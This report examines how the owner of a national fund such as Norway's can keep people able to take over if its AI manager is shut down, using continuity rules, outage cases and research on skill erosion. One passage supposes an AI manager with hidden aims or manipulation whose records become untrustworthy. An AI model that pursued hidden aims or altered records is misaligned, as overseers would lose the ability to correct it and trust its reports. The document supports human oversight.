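# Keeping people able to run a national fund if its AI manager is shut down

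## The fund, its AI manager and the right to replace it

A national fund, or sovereign wealth fund, is a pool of investments that a state owns on behalf of its citizens. Governments may fund them from oil and gas revenue, trade surpluses or pension contributions. The largest is Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which received its first deposit in 1996 and held 22,014 billion kroner (more than $2 trillion) at the end of September 2026, according to Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026).

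States rarely pick the investments themselves. Norway's fund belongs to the people, represented by Government and Parliament. The Ministry of Finance is formally responsible for the fund and delegates its daily running to the central bank, Norges Bank, which manages it through an arm of about 700 people, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). This description comes from *Strategy 28*, NBIM's plan until 2028.

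The manager must follow a mandate, the written instructions and limits under which it runs the fund. Norway's mandate calls for the highest possible return after costs at an acceptable level of risk. It sets a benchmark index of 70 percent shares and 30 percent bonds, and the manager must return to that split when the fund drifts too far from it. At most 7 percent of the fund may go into unlisted real estate and at most 2 percent into renewable energy infrastructure. Within these limits, NBIM buys, sells and votes its shares without asking the ministry. Trond Grande, its deputy chief executive, told Observer that the mandate is the main constraint on how far the fund can depart from the market.

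An AI manager would be an AI system with delegated authority to choose, trade and vote a fund's holdings within such a mandate. It could take NBIM's place, or take one of the narrower mandates that NBIM gives to its own portfolio managers and to outside firms. Its authority would distinguish it from ordinary automation. NBIM handles 49 million transactions a year and automates 98 percent of them, but people still decide what the fund should own. An AI manager would decide which of about 7,000 companies to hold above or below their benchmark weight, when to trade, how to vote at shareholder meetings and what to tell the ministry about those decisions.

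### What the replacement right leaves out

The replacement right is the legal power of the fund's owner to remove the manager and appoint another. This power is routine with human managers. NBIM reviews its portfolios against performance and risk thresholds and discontinues strategies that fail. If it drops an outside firm, other firms want the business, and NBIM's own staff can hold the shares in the meantime.

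The right to replace the AI manager moves authority from one party to another, but it doesn't make the second party able to use that authority. The owner also needs fallback capacity, meaning the people, records, systems and authority that let humans run the fund after the AI manager stops. This capacity must be enough to keep the fund running through the takeover, the period from the shutdown until another manager has full control.

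Suppose an AI manager starts to do something the ministry dislikes, such as voting against the state's published principles or taking as much risk as the mandate allows. The ministry has to weigh the harm of leaving it in place against the harm it expects from a takeover. If a team is ready to run the fund, a takeover is a nuisance, and the ministry can act on modest grounds. If nobody is ready, a takeover might mean weeks in which no one can trade competently or answer for the portfolio, and the ministry will put up with anything that looks less bad than that, even under an identically worded contract.

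This problem gets worse over time, because evidence of harm tends to come in pieces, each of them arguable, while the disruption of a takeover is certain and immediate. An owner that asks every quarter whether the latest piece justifies the disruption can reasonably answer no each time and end up tolerating a total harm that it would never have accepted at the start.

The company that supplies the AI manager can make the same calculation. If it knows that the ministry cannot easily leave, it can raise its fee at renewal, refuse an audit or swap the underlying model without asking, up to the point where leaving becomes cheaper. Economists call this the hold-up problem. On a $2 trillion fund, a fee rise of just one basis point (0.01%) would cost $200 million a year.

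All this is reasoning about incentives, with no record of cases behind it, and there are two good objections.

Instead of keeping people able to run the fund, the owner could hire a second AI manager from a rival company. In *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund*, King (2026) reports that Oscar Hjelde, an AI engineer at NBIM, has called the models a commodity, with the competitive edge lying in the business context around them. If he is right, rivals should be easy to find, and a credible rival may be all the owner needs in a dispute over fees. But after some years of AI management, much of that context would be in the AI manager's own files, making it harder to replace. A rival also wouldn't help if the cause of the shutdown affected several suppliers at once, and someone would still have to test the new manager and run the fund until it started.

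The other objection is that a fund like Norway's barely needs a manager in the short run. It stays close to its benchmark, has no short-term liabilities and rarely has to sell. In 2025 it trailed the benchmark by 0.28 percentage points, or about 59 billion kroner on its year-end value, which is a lot of money but a small fraction of the fund. If the portfolio were left unchanged for a few weeks, the cost might be modest. I think this is the stronger objection, and it does reduce the human capacity an index-like fund needs.

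The right to replace the manager protects the owner less in a crisis. Norges Bank warned the ministry in September 2026, Observer reports, that the fund's size severely limits rapid selling when markets fall. A new manager therefore inherits the old one's portfolio and cannot change it quickly, so an owner that replaces its manager late cannot count on undoing the damage.

### Three ways for an AI manager to stop

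How much a human team needs depends on why the AI manager stopped. In a planned replacement, the owner gives notice, and the AI manager keeps working while its successors read the files, question it about its positions and make their own decisions in parallel. The supplier has little commercial reason to help a departing customer, so the contract must require it to help.

In a sudden loss of service, the system becomes unavailable even though nothing suggests that its past work was bad. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable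 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), but Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, after the New York exchange had closed. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that running Fable 5 sessions ended in errors, developers' requests to the model failed, and new sessions opened on the user's default model or on an older one, Opus 4.8. The restrictions lasted just under three weeks. Digi.no's *USA fjerner Anthropics KI-begrensninger* (2026) reported their end on 2 July, when Mythos 5 was returning only for a selected group of American companies.

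A fund whose AI manager ran on Fable 5 would have had one weekend before most markets reopened. It could have let Opus 4.8 take over, but the ministry would then have had two days to decide whether to accept a system other than the one it had approved. This was a mild case, because Anthropic's other models kept working. An order covering every model from every American supplier would leave a Norwegian owner without that fallback. Hans Christian Holte, director of the Norwegian AI body KI Norge, said the episode showed that Norway was vulnerable (Mehammer, 2026, *KI-stansen fra USA vekker suverenitetsdebatt*).

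Loss of trust is harder to deal with. If the owner stops the AI manager because it suspects error, manipulation or hidden aims, everything the system produced is also suspect, including its records, code, valuations and advice on which positions are safe to keep. The team then has to rebuild from sources the AI manager could not alter. The main one is the custodian, the institution that holds the fund's securities and keeps its own record of them. The custodian can confirm what the fund owns, but not why the fund owns it or what the AI manager told company boards.

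*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the word "debris" for what remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system. This debris includes AI outputs that staff have filed as facts, routines that still follow the system's categories, and human judgement weakened by disuse. If this happened at a fund, a risk rating from a distrusted AI manager could keep influencing decisions for years because nobody remembers where it came from.

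The paper is conceptual, and its two cases are not equally well documented. Amazon dropped a recruiting tool that had learned to mark down women's applications, but Frimpong acknowledges that the tool's effect on later hiring there is inferred. The Dutch case has a public record. The tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm on childcare benefits from 2013 to 2019, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. According to government reports that year, compensation had reached fewer than half of the recognised victims, so repair can continue for years after a system is shut down. In neither case did the owners suspect the system of deceiving them, which is the situation a fund should fear most.

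An owner may not know at first which situation it is in. The US government acted in June out of concern about misuse, while Anthropic held that the evidence showed only a narrow, already known weakness. A fund that depended on the model would have lost its service and, for a while, would have had to consider whether it wanted the model back.

### What funds do with AI now

People still run NBIM. Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* reports that in March 2026 about half of the fund's 700 staff were writing their own tools with Claude, mainly to gather information. Stian Kirkeberg, the head of machine learning and AI, expected the fund to later let agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) take limited decisions while staff monitored them. The fund was not doing so yet because the tools still made errors. Nicolai Tangen, the chief executive, said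 the fund had not automated its investment decisions, except that it used AI to analyse when to trade. He expected headcount to stay near 700, with jobs moving from administration towards investment.

Six weeks later Tangen (2026), in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, told a parliamentary committee that all 680 employees used AI daily and that more than half wrote code. He also claimed a productivity gain of over 20 percent, based on staff self-reports. According to cash.ch's *Norwegens Staatsfonds setzt auf KI zur Früherkennung von Investmentrisiken*, the fund uses AI to flag newly bought companies with possible links to forced labour, corruption or fraud within 24 hours, and a person checks the information before any decision.

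Other funds look broadly similar from public accounts. Invesco's *AI in Sovereign Investing* draws on interviews at 90 sovereign wealth funds and 54 central banks. Research and summarising information were by far the most common uses of AI, and far fewer institutions used it to build portfolios or execute trades. WAM's *Microsoft UAE, G42 explore human-led, agent-operated businesses at SIF 2026* (2026) relays a supplier's account of an unnamed Abu Dhabi fund. In October 2026 a manager at Inception, part of the Emirati technology group G42, said the fund has AI argue against each proposed deal before the investment committee decides, and people check the analysis. In all these accounts AI prepares decisions and people make them. Funds disclose unevenly, though, so one could have gone further without announcing it.

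NBIM, with 700 employees, probably has fallback capacity today, since its people make the decisions. Staff size would be much weaker evidence of that capacity once an AI manager was in charge, because the staff might depend on the same supplier as the manager. Half of them build with Claude, and King reports that Anthropic is among the partners that train NBIM's "AI ambassadors", employees who spread the technology through their departments. If the AI manager also ran on Claude, one order like the one in June could at once stop the manager and the tools people would use to replace it.

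If the 20 percent gain is real, the fund's 680 employees now do work that would take roughly 816 people without the AI tools. If the tools stopped, the fund would be short by the work of 136 people, before it took on anything the AI manager used to do. It could bear some of this loss. Portfolio managers hold about 3,200 company meetings a year, and preparing for each typically takes three hours without the AI assistant they now use. Doing this by hand again would take 9,600 hours a year, or perhaps six full-time jobs. Screening 7,000 companies through local media in many languages would be much harder to do by hand, because the fund has only one employee for every ten companies, including lawyers and administrators.

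NBIM's strategy commits it to disaster recovery and to managing its dependence on third parties, and its staff have also had coding tools from other firms. To know whether it could use its right to replace the AI manager, a ministry would have to ask how many people could run the fund on a day when the manager's supplier was unavailable, and with which tools.

### Where the evidence comes from

A human takeover from the AI manager of a national fund has no close precedent, so the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields. Pension funds regularly dismiss managers and move portfolios, so they are the best guide to the mechanics and cost of a handover. But the people on both sides of these transfers have been managing money all along, so pension funds provide no evidence about lost skill. Accounting is a better guide to that because it is office work that relies on judgement, and software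 has taken over parts of it. However, there are few cases, and accountants who are slow to relearn a task do not risk losses from market movements in the meantime.

Aviation researchers have measured how manual skill decays, and the industry has long experience of rules that require recent practice. But a pilot takes over a working aircraft within seconds, after rehearsing in a realistic simulator. A fund team would have more time but would know far less about what it was taking over. Nuclear power shows, more narrowly, that regulators can make operators pay for trained people to stand ready for events that almost never happen. Of the five fields, only AI outages involve the technology itself, but most outages are short, and the affected users were seldom responsible for a portfolio that markets repriced every day.

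## What a replacement team must do, and how soon

If the AI manager is shut down, neglecting some of the jobs involved in running the fund would do damage within hours, while others could wait half a year. The owner can work out in advance which jobs the replacement team must resume on the first day.

### The jobs inside a fund

The team first has to find out what the AI manager was doing when it was shut down. Brokers may still hold its orders and will carry them out unless someone cancels them, which could push the fund past the mandate's risk limits.

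After that, outsiders set most of the urgent deadlines. When a derivative contract moves against the fund, the fund must hand over cash or bonds, called margin, usually by the next business day. If it doesn't, the other side can close the contract. Settlement, the exchange of securities for money, follows one business day after a trade in the United States and two in most of Europe, so the replacement team must complete a day or two of trades that the AI manager agreed before the shutdown. The team must also renew currency hedges, contracts that fix an exchange rate in advance, as they expire.

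Dividends reach the custodian without any action by the fund, but some corporate actions require a choice by a set date. In a rights issue, for example, a company offers its shareholders new shares at a discount, and a shareholder who doesn't respond can lose the value of the offer. Shareholder votes also have a deadline, typically some days before the meeting. Partners in private assets such as office buildings and wind farms can call for money the fund has promised them, often with about ten business days' notice.

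The owner has more control over the other deadlines. It decides when the fund pays the treasury or the citizens, though it may have fixed those dates in law. It also decides how often it wants a valuation and accounts, and how far the portfolio may drift from its intended split between shares and bonds before someone rebalances it. Choosing which companies to own has no outside deadline.

### From harm to a deadline

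Continuity planners use business impact analysis to turn a list like this into deadlines. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, insurers and pension funds, defines the main quantities in its *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026).

For each function, the planner estimates the harm from each day of interruption and adds up the daily harms. If H(t) is the total harm after t days and L is the most harm the owner will accept, the maximum tolerable outage is the largest t for which H(t) is at most L. Some harms grow steadily, some compound, and some occur all at once on a particular date.

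A fund with $200 billion of one-month currency hedges that expire evenly over the month's 21 business days would lose about $9.5 billion of protection each day if nobody renewed them. If its owner will accept a loss of up to $500 million from a 2 percent currency move, no more than $25 billion can go unhedged, and the fund would reach that limit after 2.6 days. An owner willing to lose $1 billion would have just over five days. The deadline depends mostly on the acceptable loss, L, which is a political choice that the ministry should make before a shutdown.

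The recovery time objective comes next, and it must be shorter than the maximum tolerable outage because recoveries run late. If the clock starts when the AI manager stops, the objective must also include the time people take to notice the failure and decide what to do. Suppose margin payments must resume within eight hours. If staff need an hour to notice the failure and the ministry needs four to appoint the replacement team, the team has three hours left to resume payments.

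The planner then asks how few people and systems could deliver an acceptable service. APRA calls this minimum the recovery level objective and expects firms to set one when the return to normal may take a long time.

There is also a limit on how much recent data the business can lose, called the recovery point objective, which APRA expresses as a length of time. For an AI manager, the loss depends on the age of the newest record that people can read and trust without the AI. The custodian's list of holdings might be a day old, but a usable record of the reasons for them might be months old or might not exist.

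The last step is to check how the functions depend on each other. A team can't pay the treasury without cash, and it can't raise cash without knowing what the fund owns and being able to settle a sale. So if payments must resume within a day, settlement must also resume within a day.

### A worked example for a $2 trillion fund

The table applies the method to an invented fund of $2 trillion, 70 percent of it in shares and 30 percent in bonds. Every figure in it is an assumption. The fund pays out 3 percent a year in monthly instalments of $5 billion, trades $4 billion a day, holds $100 billion of derivatives that require margin, has the currency hedges described above, and owns shares in 7,000 companies. Sixty percent of those companies hold their annual meetings within the same 13 weeks. Interest rates are 4 percent.

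| Function | Assumed harm if it stops | Maximum tolerable outage | Recovery time objective | Minimum people | Systems and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open orders and risk limits | Up to $4 billion a day may trade with nobody checking | 4 hours | 2 hours | 6 | Brokers' lists of open orders, authority to cancel them |
| Margin and collateral | $1 billion due the day after a 1% market move; default if unpaid | 1 day | 8 hours | 8 | Counterparties' statements, cash and bonds at the custodian, signatories |
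| Trade settlement | Up to $8 billion of trades unpaid; $0.9 million a day in interest, plus penalties | 2 days | 1 day | 15 | Brokers' confirmations, access to the custodian |
| Currency hedges | $9.5 billion of protection lapses each day | 2 days | 1 day | 5 | List of contracts and expiry dates, agreements with several banks |
| Payments to treasury and citizens | $5 billion late | 2 days after the due date | 1 day | 5 | List of recipients, bank access |
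| Dividends and corporate actions | $50 million lost on one lapsed rights issue | 1 week | 3 days | 8 | Custodian's notices of coming events |
| Private assets | Default on a call for promised money | 2 weeks | 1 week | 20 | Contracts, names of partners and property managers |
| Share votes and board appointments | About 65 meetings a day missed in season | 2 weeks | 1 week | 12 | Voting platform, published voting policy |
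| Valuation and accounts | Owner cannot confirm the fund's value | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 15 | Custodian's prices, last audited accounts, outside valuers |
| Rebalancing | Portfolio drifts from its 70/30 split | 3 months | 6 weeks | 10 | Benchmark data, trading desk |
| Choosing investments | $8 million a day, if the manager would have beaten the index by 0.1 points a year | 12 months | 6 months | 60 | Research, company contacts, full trading systems |

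On these assumptions, 14 posts cover the functions that must resume within hours. The total rises to 47 posts within three days, 94 within two weeks and 164 once people are choosing investments again. The first 14 posts need cover whenever a major market is open, which would take 42 people working in three shifts. A few simple rules, such as a halt to all new trading, could cover several functions at once and reduce these numbers.

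Rebalancing can wait because even a crash changes the portfolio's split between shares and bonds only modestly. If shares fell by 20 percent while bonds held steady, the fund would be worth $1.72 trillion and shares would still make up 65 percent of it. The team would have to buy $84 billion of shares to bring them back to 70 percent. If it delayed and shares then outperformed bonds by 10 percent, the fund would miss out on $8.4 billion, or about half a percent of its value. If shares kept falling, the delay would save money. The harm from waiting is a wider range of possible outcomes, which an owner with no short-term debts can bear for a while.

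The bottom row is doubtful for a different reason. A fund whose manager earns less than the index, as Norway's did in 2025, would lose nothing by pausing the manager's investment choices.

An owner could also remove rows from the table by changing what the fund holds. A fund with no derivatives has no margin calls, and dropping currency hedges would remove another row but increase exposure to exchange rates. The owner would have to make these changes while the AI manager was still running and probably making good use of both derivatives and hedges.

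### Three trading days in September 2022

The margin row has the best real evidence behind it, from British pension funds.

Many of these funds used liability-driven investment (LDI), in which a fund borrows to hold more long-term gilts (UK government bonds), so that its assets rise and fall with the pensions it owes. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, explained the mechanism to a parliamentary committee with a simplified example. An LDI fund holds gilts worth 100 and has borrowed 50, which leaves a cushion of 50. If gilt prices fall by 30 percent, the gilts are worth 70, the debt is still 50, and the cushion shrinks to 20. The LDI fund must then sell gilts or ask the pension funds that invest in it for money.

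On Friday 23 September 2022 the government announced a growth plan, and long-term gilt yields rose by 0.3 percentage points in a day, which meant gilt prices fell. LDI managers first raised concerns with the Bank that day. By Monday evening their reports implied forced sales of at least £50 billion, in a market that had recently traded about £12 billion a day. On Tuesday evening several managers told the Bank that multiple funds were about to have negative net value and would probably have to begin winding up the next morning, three trading days and a weekend after the first warning.

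Bank staff designed an intervention overnight and announced it late on Wednesday morning. Thirty-year yields fell by more than a percentage point that day. *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) records that the Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 working days (£12.1 billion conventional and £7.2 billion linked to inflation) and had sold them all by 12 January 2023. The Bank had initially announced auctions for up to £65 billion.

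Many pension funds could not pay because moving money took too long, not because they lacked wealth. Cunliffe noted that a pension fund could be better off overall when yields rose, because the value of the pensions it owed fell by more than the value of its assets. But many LDI funds pooled the investments of a large number of small and medium-sized pension funds, which could not supply new capital as fast as prices were falling.

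In *LDI minimum resilience* (2023), Bank of England staff assumed that pension funds should be able to deliver collateral within five days, and judged that LDI funds should withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. About 1.7 points of this covers a once-in-a-century move over five days, and 0.8 covers the ordinary risks of each fund's own assets. Funds that could not meet the five-day standard would have to withstand a larger shock, based on how long they needed to receive collateral. The UK's Pensions Regulator (2024) reports that it issued guidance on the subject in April 2023.

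An owner could make the same trade-off with a standby team, letting it be slower if the fund keeps more cash readily available. If price moves on different days were independent, the typical size of the total move would grow with the square root of time. A team that needed ten days would then need a cash buffer about 1.4 times as large as one that needed five. In a crisis, forced selling on one day causes prices to fall the next, so the ratio would be higher.

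National funds don't usually borrow on this scale. The LDI managers also stayed at work throughout, so the episode doesn't show how quickly a new team could take over. It does set an upper limit on how long a fund could wait if it has borrowed or holds large derivative positions. A national fund might also have no central bank able to rescue it. The Bank of England could buy gilts because they are priced in pounds, which it can create, but Norges Bank cannot create the dollars and euros that a fund invested abroad would owe.

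### UniSuper's two weeks without its records

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, had the opposite problem when it kept its investment managers but lost many of its other systems. It managed over A$135 billion for more than 647,000 members, according to UniSuper (2024).

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains the cause. In early 2023, Google's operators used an internal tool to set up part of UniSuper's computing and left one field blank. By default, the tool gave the service a one-year term and deleted it when the term ended. Google's systems sent no warning because they warned customers only about deletions the customers had requested.

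UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024) collects the fund's statements as they appeared. The fund first reported the disruption on 2 May. Members could log in again on 9 May, request withdrawals online on 10 May and use the mobile app by 13 May. The last service, a set of retirement calculators, returned on 15 May. A backlog of requests remained on 17 May.

UniSuper had kept duplicates in two locations, but the deletion removed both. It is slightly unclear which backups survived. UniSuper credited backups held with another provider. Google wrote that backups in its own separate storage service, in the same region, also survived and were instrumental in the recovery, together with another company's backup software. UniSuper later referred readers to Google's account as a clarification. In both accounts, the useful copies were outside the service that Google's system had deleted. UniSuper's *What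 we have learned from our systems outage* (2025) reports that no member data was lost. An external audit found the backup arrangements crucial to the recovery.

Although the data was safe, full restoration took about two weeks because the teams had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications, along with their network and security settings. Similarly, a copy of an AI manager's files would preserve its information, but people would still have to build a system that could use it.

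Investment and pension payments continued as normal. The fund's calendar may have helped, since UniSuper wrote on 6 May that the next regular pension payment was due on 15 May, and most services were back by then. Other harms could be repaired afterwards. Members who had asked in writing to move their savings between investments got the date they would have had without the outage, and UniSuper presumably covered any difference in price. The maximum tolerable outage can be longer where the fund can later put people back where they would have been, which it can't do after a missed vote or a default on margin.

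The State of Alaska's pension office had a smaller version of the problem in November 2024, when it lost about a week of retirement processing but expected to pay new retirees on time, according to the University of Alaska's *State of Alaska Division of Retirement and Benefits (DRB) Outage* (2024).

Pension funds pay early when they can choose the date of a disruption. CSC, an Australian public pension fund, planned a limited service from 13 to 26 February 2026 while it changed systems, and moved all pensions due in that window to 11 February. HESTA, another Australian fund, changed its administrator, which cut off more than a million members from their accounts until June. It also paid April and May pensions early, as reported in International Business Times' *HESTA Super Freeze To Affect Over 1 Million Australians Until June*. Even a planned change can close a service for weeks, but paying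 early protects the people who live on the money. The owner of a national fund could also protect them in a sudden shutdown by keeping one month's payments in an account that the AI manager doesn't control. In the worked example, that would be $5 billion, or a quarter of one percent of the fund.

These cases support the limits for margin, payments and records. They do not test the limits for private assets, votes and choosing investments, where judgement matters most, because professional investors were available in every case. Those limits are based on reasoning alone.

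### What continuity rules require

Regulators have begun to demand this kind of planning from financial firms. The broadest law is the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). *Article 28 General principles* (2022) requires a firm that relies on an outside technology service for a critical or important function to have an exit strategy. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the quality of service to clients. Its exit plans must be documented, sufficiently tested and periodically reviewed, and must show how it would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them back in-house.

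The preamble to the law defines technology services broadly, so an AI manager that a supplier ran over the internet would probably count as one. The preamble also favours contracts that keep the old supplier working during a transition. Such contracts help with a planned replacement, but not with one that follows a government order or a loss of trust.

Australia's rules come closest to a duty to keep people ready. Under APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), in force since 1 July 2026, pension funds must treat investment management and fund administration as critical operations unless they can justify doing otherwise. For each critical operation, they must set a maximum period of disruption, a maximum loss of data and a minimum level of service. They must hold an exercise every year and tell APRA within 24 hours if a disruption exceeds these limits. They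 may rely on a supplier only if they can still meet their obligations in full.

The standard also makes it hard for a fund to justify missing its requirements by pointing to a supplier's fixed terms. APRA excuses firms from some contract and exit requirements when they cannot negotiate, but only in contracts with certain types of institution, such as central banks, stock exchanges and payment systems. AI companies are not on the list, although APRA can grant individual exemptions.

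CPS 230 requires a firm to maintain the capabilities its continuity plan needs, "including access to people, resources and technology". A footnote allows another party to hold those capabilities under contract. A pension fund could therefore comply by contracting with a second investment manager, and the standard does not prohibit that manager from being another AI system.

UK supervisors call it a stressed exit when a firm has to leave a supplier because the supplier has failed, rather than through a planned change of contract. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks and insurers to prepare for both kinds of exit, but lets them choose between another supplier and their own staff. ISO 22301, the voluntary international standard for business continuity, is built around the impact analysis described above and also leaves the choice of solution to the organisation.

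None of these four therefore obliges a firm to keep people who can do the work themselves. For most technology this is sensible, since a bank that loses its email supplier needs working email and has no reason to train staff to work without it. The lack of such a requirement matters when one event could stop every supplier, or when the owner has come to distrust AI managers in general. An owner that wanted human capacity would have to require in the mandate that the people named in the continuity plan can meet its limits without any system from the AI manager's supplier.

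Even the existing rules might apply to a national fund only if it chooses to adopt them. APRA's standard covers banks, insurers and pension funds, but does not list funds owned directly by the state. Sovereign funds have a joint project, the Resilience Playbook, which Australia's Future Fund chairs. But *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), the annual review of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, links that project to where the funds' capital is concentrated, which is a different problem from who could run the portfolio at short notice.

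### When the fund owns most of the economy

The worked example allows weeks for votes and board appointments because a fund like Norway's owns small stakes in thousands of companies, so a missed vote rarely changes the result. Suppose instead that a national fund owned 60 percent of the shares in all its country's companies.

If such a fund failed to vote, the owners of the other 40 percent would decide, and holders of just over 20 percent of the shares could pass a resolution. Where a company's rules require holders of half the shares to take part, the meeting could not go ahead. A fund that cast no votes for a month in the spring would either leave its companies' decisions to minority shareholders or leave the companies unable to make valid ones.

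Filling board seats would become a large administrative task. With controlling stakes in 2,000 companies, eight directors on each board and three-year terms, the fund would have to fill about 5,300 seats a year, or 21 every business day. Most companies could manage for a while without new appointments, because directors often stay on until someone replaces them. The urgent cases would be a chief executive who resigns, a takeover offer with a closing date, or a company that must issue shares to survive. A team of 12 might handle those if it had a current list of them that didn't depend on the AI manager.

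A pause would affect new firms too. Young companies typically spend more than they earn and raise money in rounds. If they do so every 18 months, a sixth of them would need cash during a three-month halt in funding. In an ordinary economy they could go to other investors. If the fund supplied most of the capital, many would have nowhere else to go, and a replacement manager could not revive a company that had already closed. For these firms, the table's 12-month limit for choosing investments would need to be cut to perhaps two or three months.

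The payments row depends most on how much of household income comes from the fund. If capital earned 40 percent of national income, and the fund owned 60 percent of that capital and paid out everything it earned, 24 percent of national income would reach people through the fund. One missed month would cost the average household about a quarter of that month's income, and the poorest, with no savings or other income, would be in trouble within days. The two-day limit would have to be cut to hours, and the reserve outside the AI manager's control would become essential.

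Raising cash would also be harder. In 2022 British LDI funds faced having to sell about four days' worth of normal trading in long-term gilts, which was more than the market could absorb. If a fund owned most of a country's shares, few domestic buyers could afford even a small part of them at short notice, so the replacement team could not rely on sales to cover the first month's payments.

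## How staff lose the skills to run the fund

In the worked example, the replacement team grows from 14 posts in the first hours to 164 once people are choosing investments again. A fund could easily fill those posts on the day it hands its portfolio to an AI manager, because its own staff did the work the week before. Ten years later, many of them will have left. Those who stayed may not have chosen an investment in that time, and the people hired since may never have chosen one.

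Deskilling is the loss of a skill after automation takes over the work. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because automation did the work from the start. The difference matters if staff have to take over from the AI, because people usually relearn a forgotten task faster than newcomers learn it.

### From a reliable system to a lost skill

For example, when the AI manager takes over responding to rights issues, one of the jobs in the table, an experienced employee might check every response. After a year she has checked 300 and found nothing wrong, so her boss reasonably gives her other work and she stops checking.

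Two years later she can still explain what a rights issue is and why the fund loses money if it ignores one. She is much less sure how to decide whether to buy the new shares or sell the right to them, which instructions the custodian will accept, and whom to call if a notice arrives late. Psychologists call knowledge of facts declarative and knowledge of how to do something procedural. People find procedural knowledge hard to write down and tend to lose it without practice.

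A colleague who joined after the AI manager took over learned the facts about rights issues on a training course. He can read the AI manager's reports on them, but he has never responded to a rights issue himself.

Meanwhile, the fund responds to every rights issue correctly and on time. It doesn't find out that neither employee can still do the job until the AI manager stops, because its accounts show no problem and her personnel file still lists her long experience with rights issues.

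### An accounting firm without its software

A Finnish accounting case followed this sequence closely. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees that also kept accounts for other companies. This work included depreciation, which spreads the cost of a machine or a building over the years it is used. Finnish companies can record one amount of depreciation in their accounts and another for tax. Their accountants have to track the difference from year to year, or it builds up and becomes hard to trace.

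The firm's accountants entered an asset's price and depreciation method into specialised software, which calculated both amounts and filled in a report laid out like the tax office's form. The software also produced answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and the supplier updated it whenever the law changed. The accountants came to trust the results without checking them.

In 2015 the firm's managers replaced this software and the main accounting system with one standard system, and the accountants had to go back to calculating depreciation in spreadsheets. They had asked for certain features in the new system but couldn't give a full list because, as one of them said, "you do not always realize what the old system did automatically."

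The old software had automatically allocated the differences between the two depreciation amounts to the individual assets. The people planning the new system considered this function a luxury and left it out. The accountants didn't realise that somebody now had to do it by hand, and the balance sheets stopped matching. One accountant recalled that it took them a year to notice, and the 2018 paper also mentions two years of missing allocations.

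According to *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), the tax agency and the firm's clients began asking about the mismatches some months after the switch, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old software's supplier, who traced the differences and produced correct tax reports. One accountant believed the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

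Both papers describe the same firm. They use the same invented name for it, give the same size and 2015 decision, and share several quotations. But the 2018 paper reports that the firm used the software for over a decade, while the 2023 paper gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015. The later paper draws on 25 interviews instead of 18 and describes what the firm used before 2008, so seven years is probably the better figure. The shorter period would mean the skill disappeared faster, which makes the case slightly more worrying.

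Two of the accountants show the difference between deskilling and never-skilling. One had 15 years at the firm and extensive experience of the work, but forgot how to do it. The other had not handled these depreciation tasks before the software arrived and never learned to do them by hand, though she was legally responsible for clients' records. She remembered paying little attention in training sessions because the software already accounted for whatever the trainer was explaining.

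To prevent this, the firm had appointed one accountant as the "key user", who attended outside training and passed on what they learned. The key user disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards, and the firm lost most of its remaining expertise.

The others gradually rebuilt the skill. They copied the old software's tax form into a spreadsheet and compared their own calculations with the results the old software had stored for long-standing clients. They studied its manual and the tax rules, solved example cases together, and wrote manuals for future colleagues. The firm required them to attend courses at the chamber of commerce and paid the former supplier for advice on the hardest cases. Skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the switch.

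A fund might not have the aids the accountants had. They could study the old software and hire its maker because nobody doubted that the software had been right. If an owner shut down its AI manager out of distrust, copying the AI manager's methods could reproduce the fault, and its supplier would be the wrong adviser. The accountants could also check their answers against tax law, while a fund team deciding whether to sell a wind farm would have no such standard.

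The missed allocation is the most useful detail for a fund, which has many similar obligations. For example, countries often withhold tax on dividends paid to foreign shareholders, and a fund may be able to reclaim some of it if it files within a few years. A fund with $1.4 trillion in shares and a dividend yield of 2 percent would receive $28 billion a year in dividends. If it could reclaim 2 percent of that, it would be owed $560 million a year. Staff who didn't know about these claims would get no warning when they failed to file, and the fund's right to the money would eventually expire.

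The evidence is limited because it comes from one firm. In 2018 only three informants had worked with both systems, and the 2023 paper includes four people who had experienced the loss themselves. The researchers arrived after the software was gone, so they relied on informants' memories and never tested anyone's skill before and after. The accountants also disliked losing the software, which might have led them to stress how hard the work became. *Navigating the Challenges of Cognitive Automation*, a teaching case by Rinta-Kahila, Ruissalo and colleagues, also describes skill erosion in an accounting company, but it is probably the same firm rather than a second example.

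### Why nobody at the firm stopped it

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skills through feedback loops. People can make a burdensome task easier by practising it attentively until they are quick, which takes a long time, or by giving it to software, which helps at once.

People who rely on software that rarely fails become complacent and assume all is well without checking. They pay less attention to the task, and their skill declines. The task then becomes harder to do by hand, which gives them another reason to leave it to the software and reinforces the cycle.

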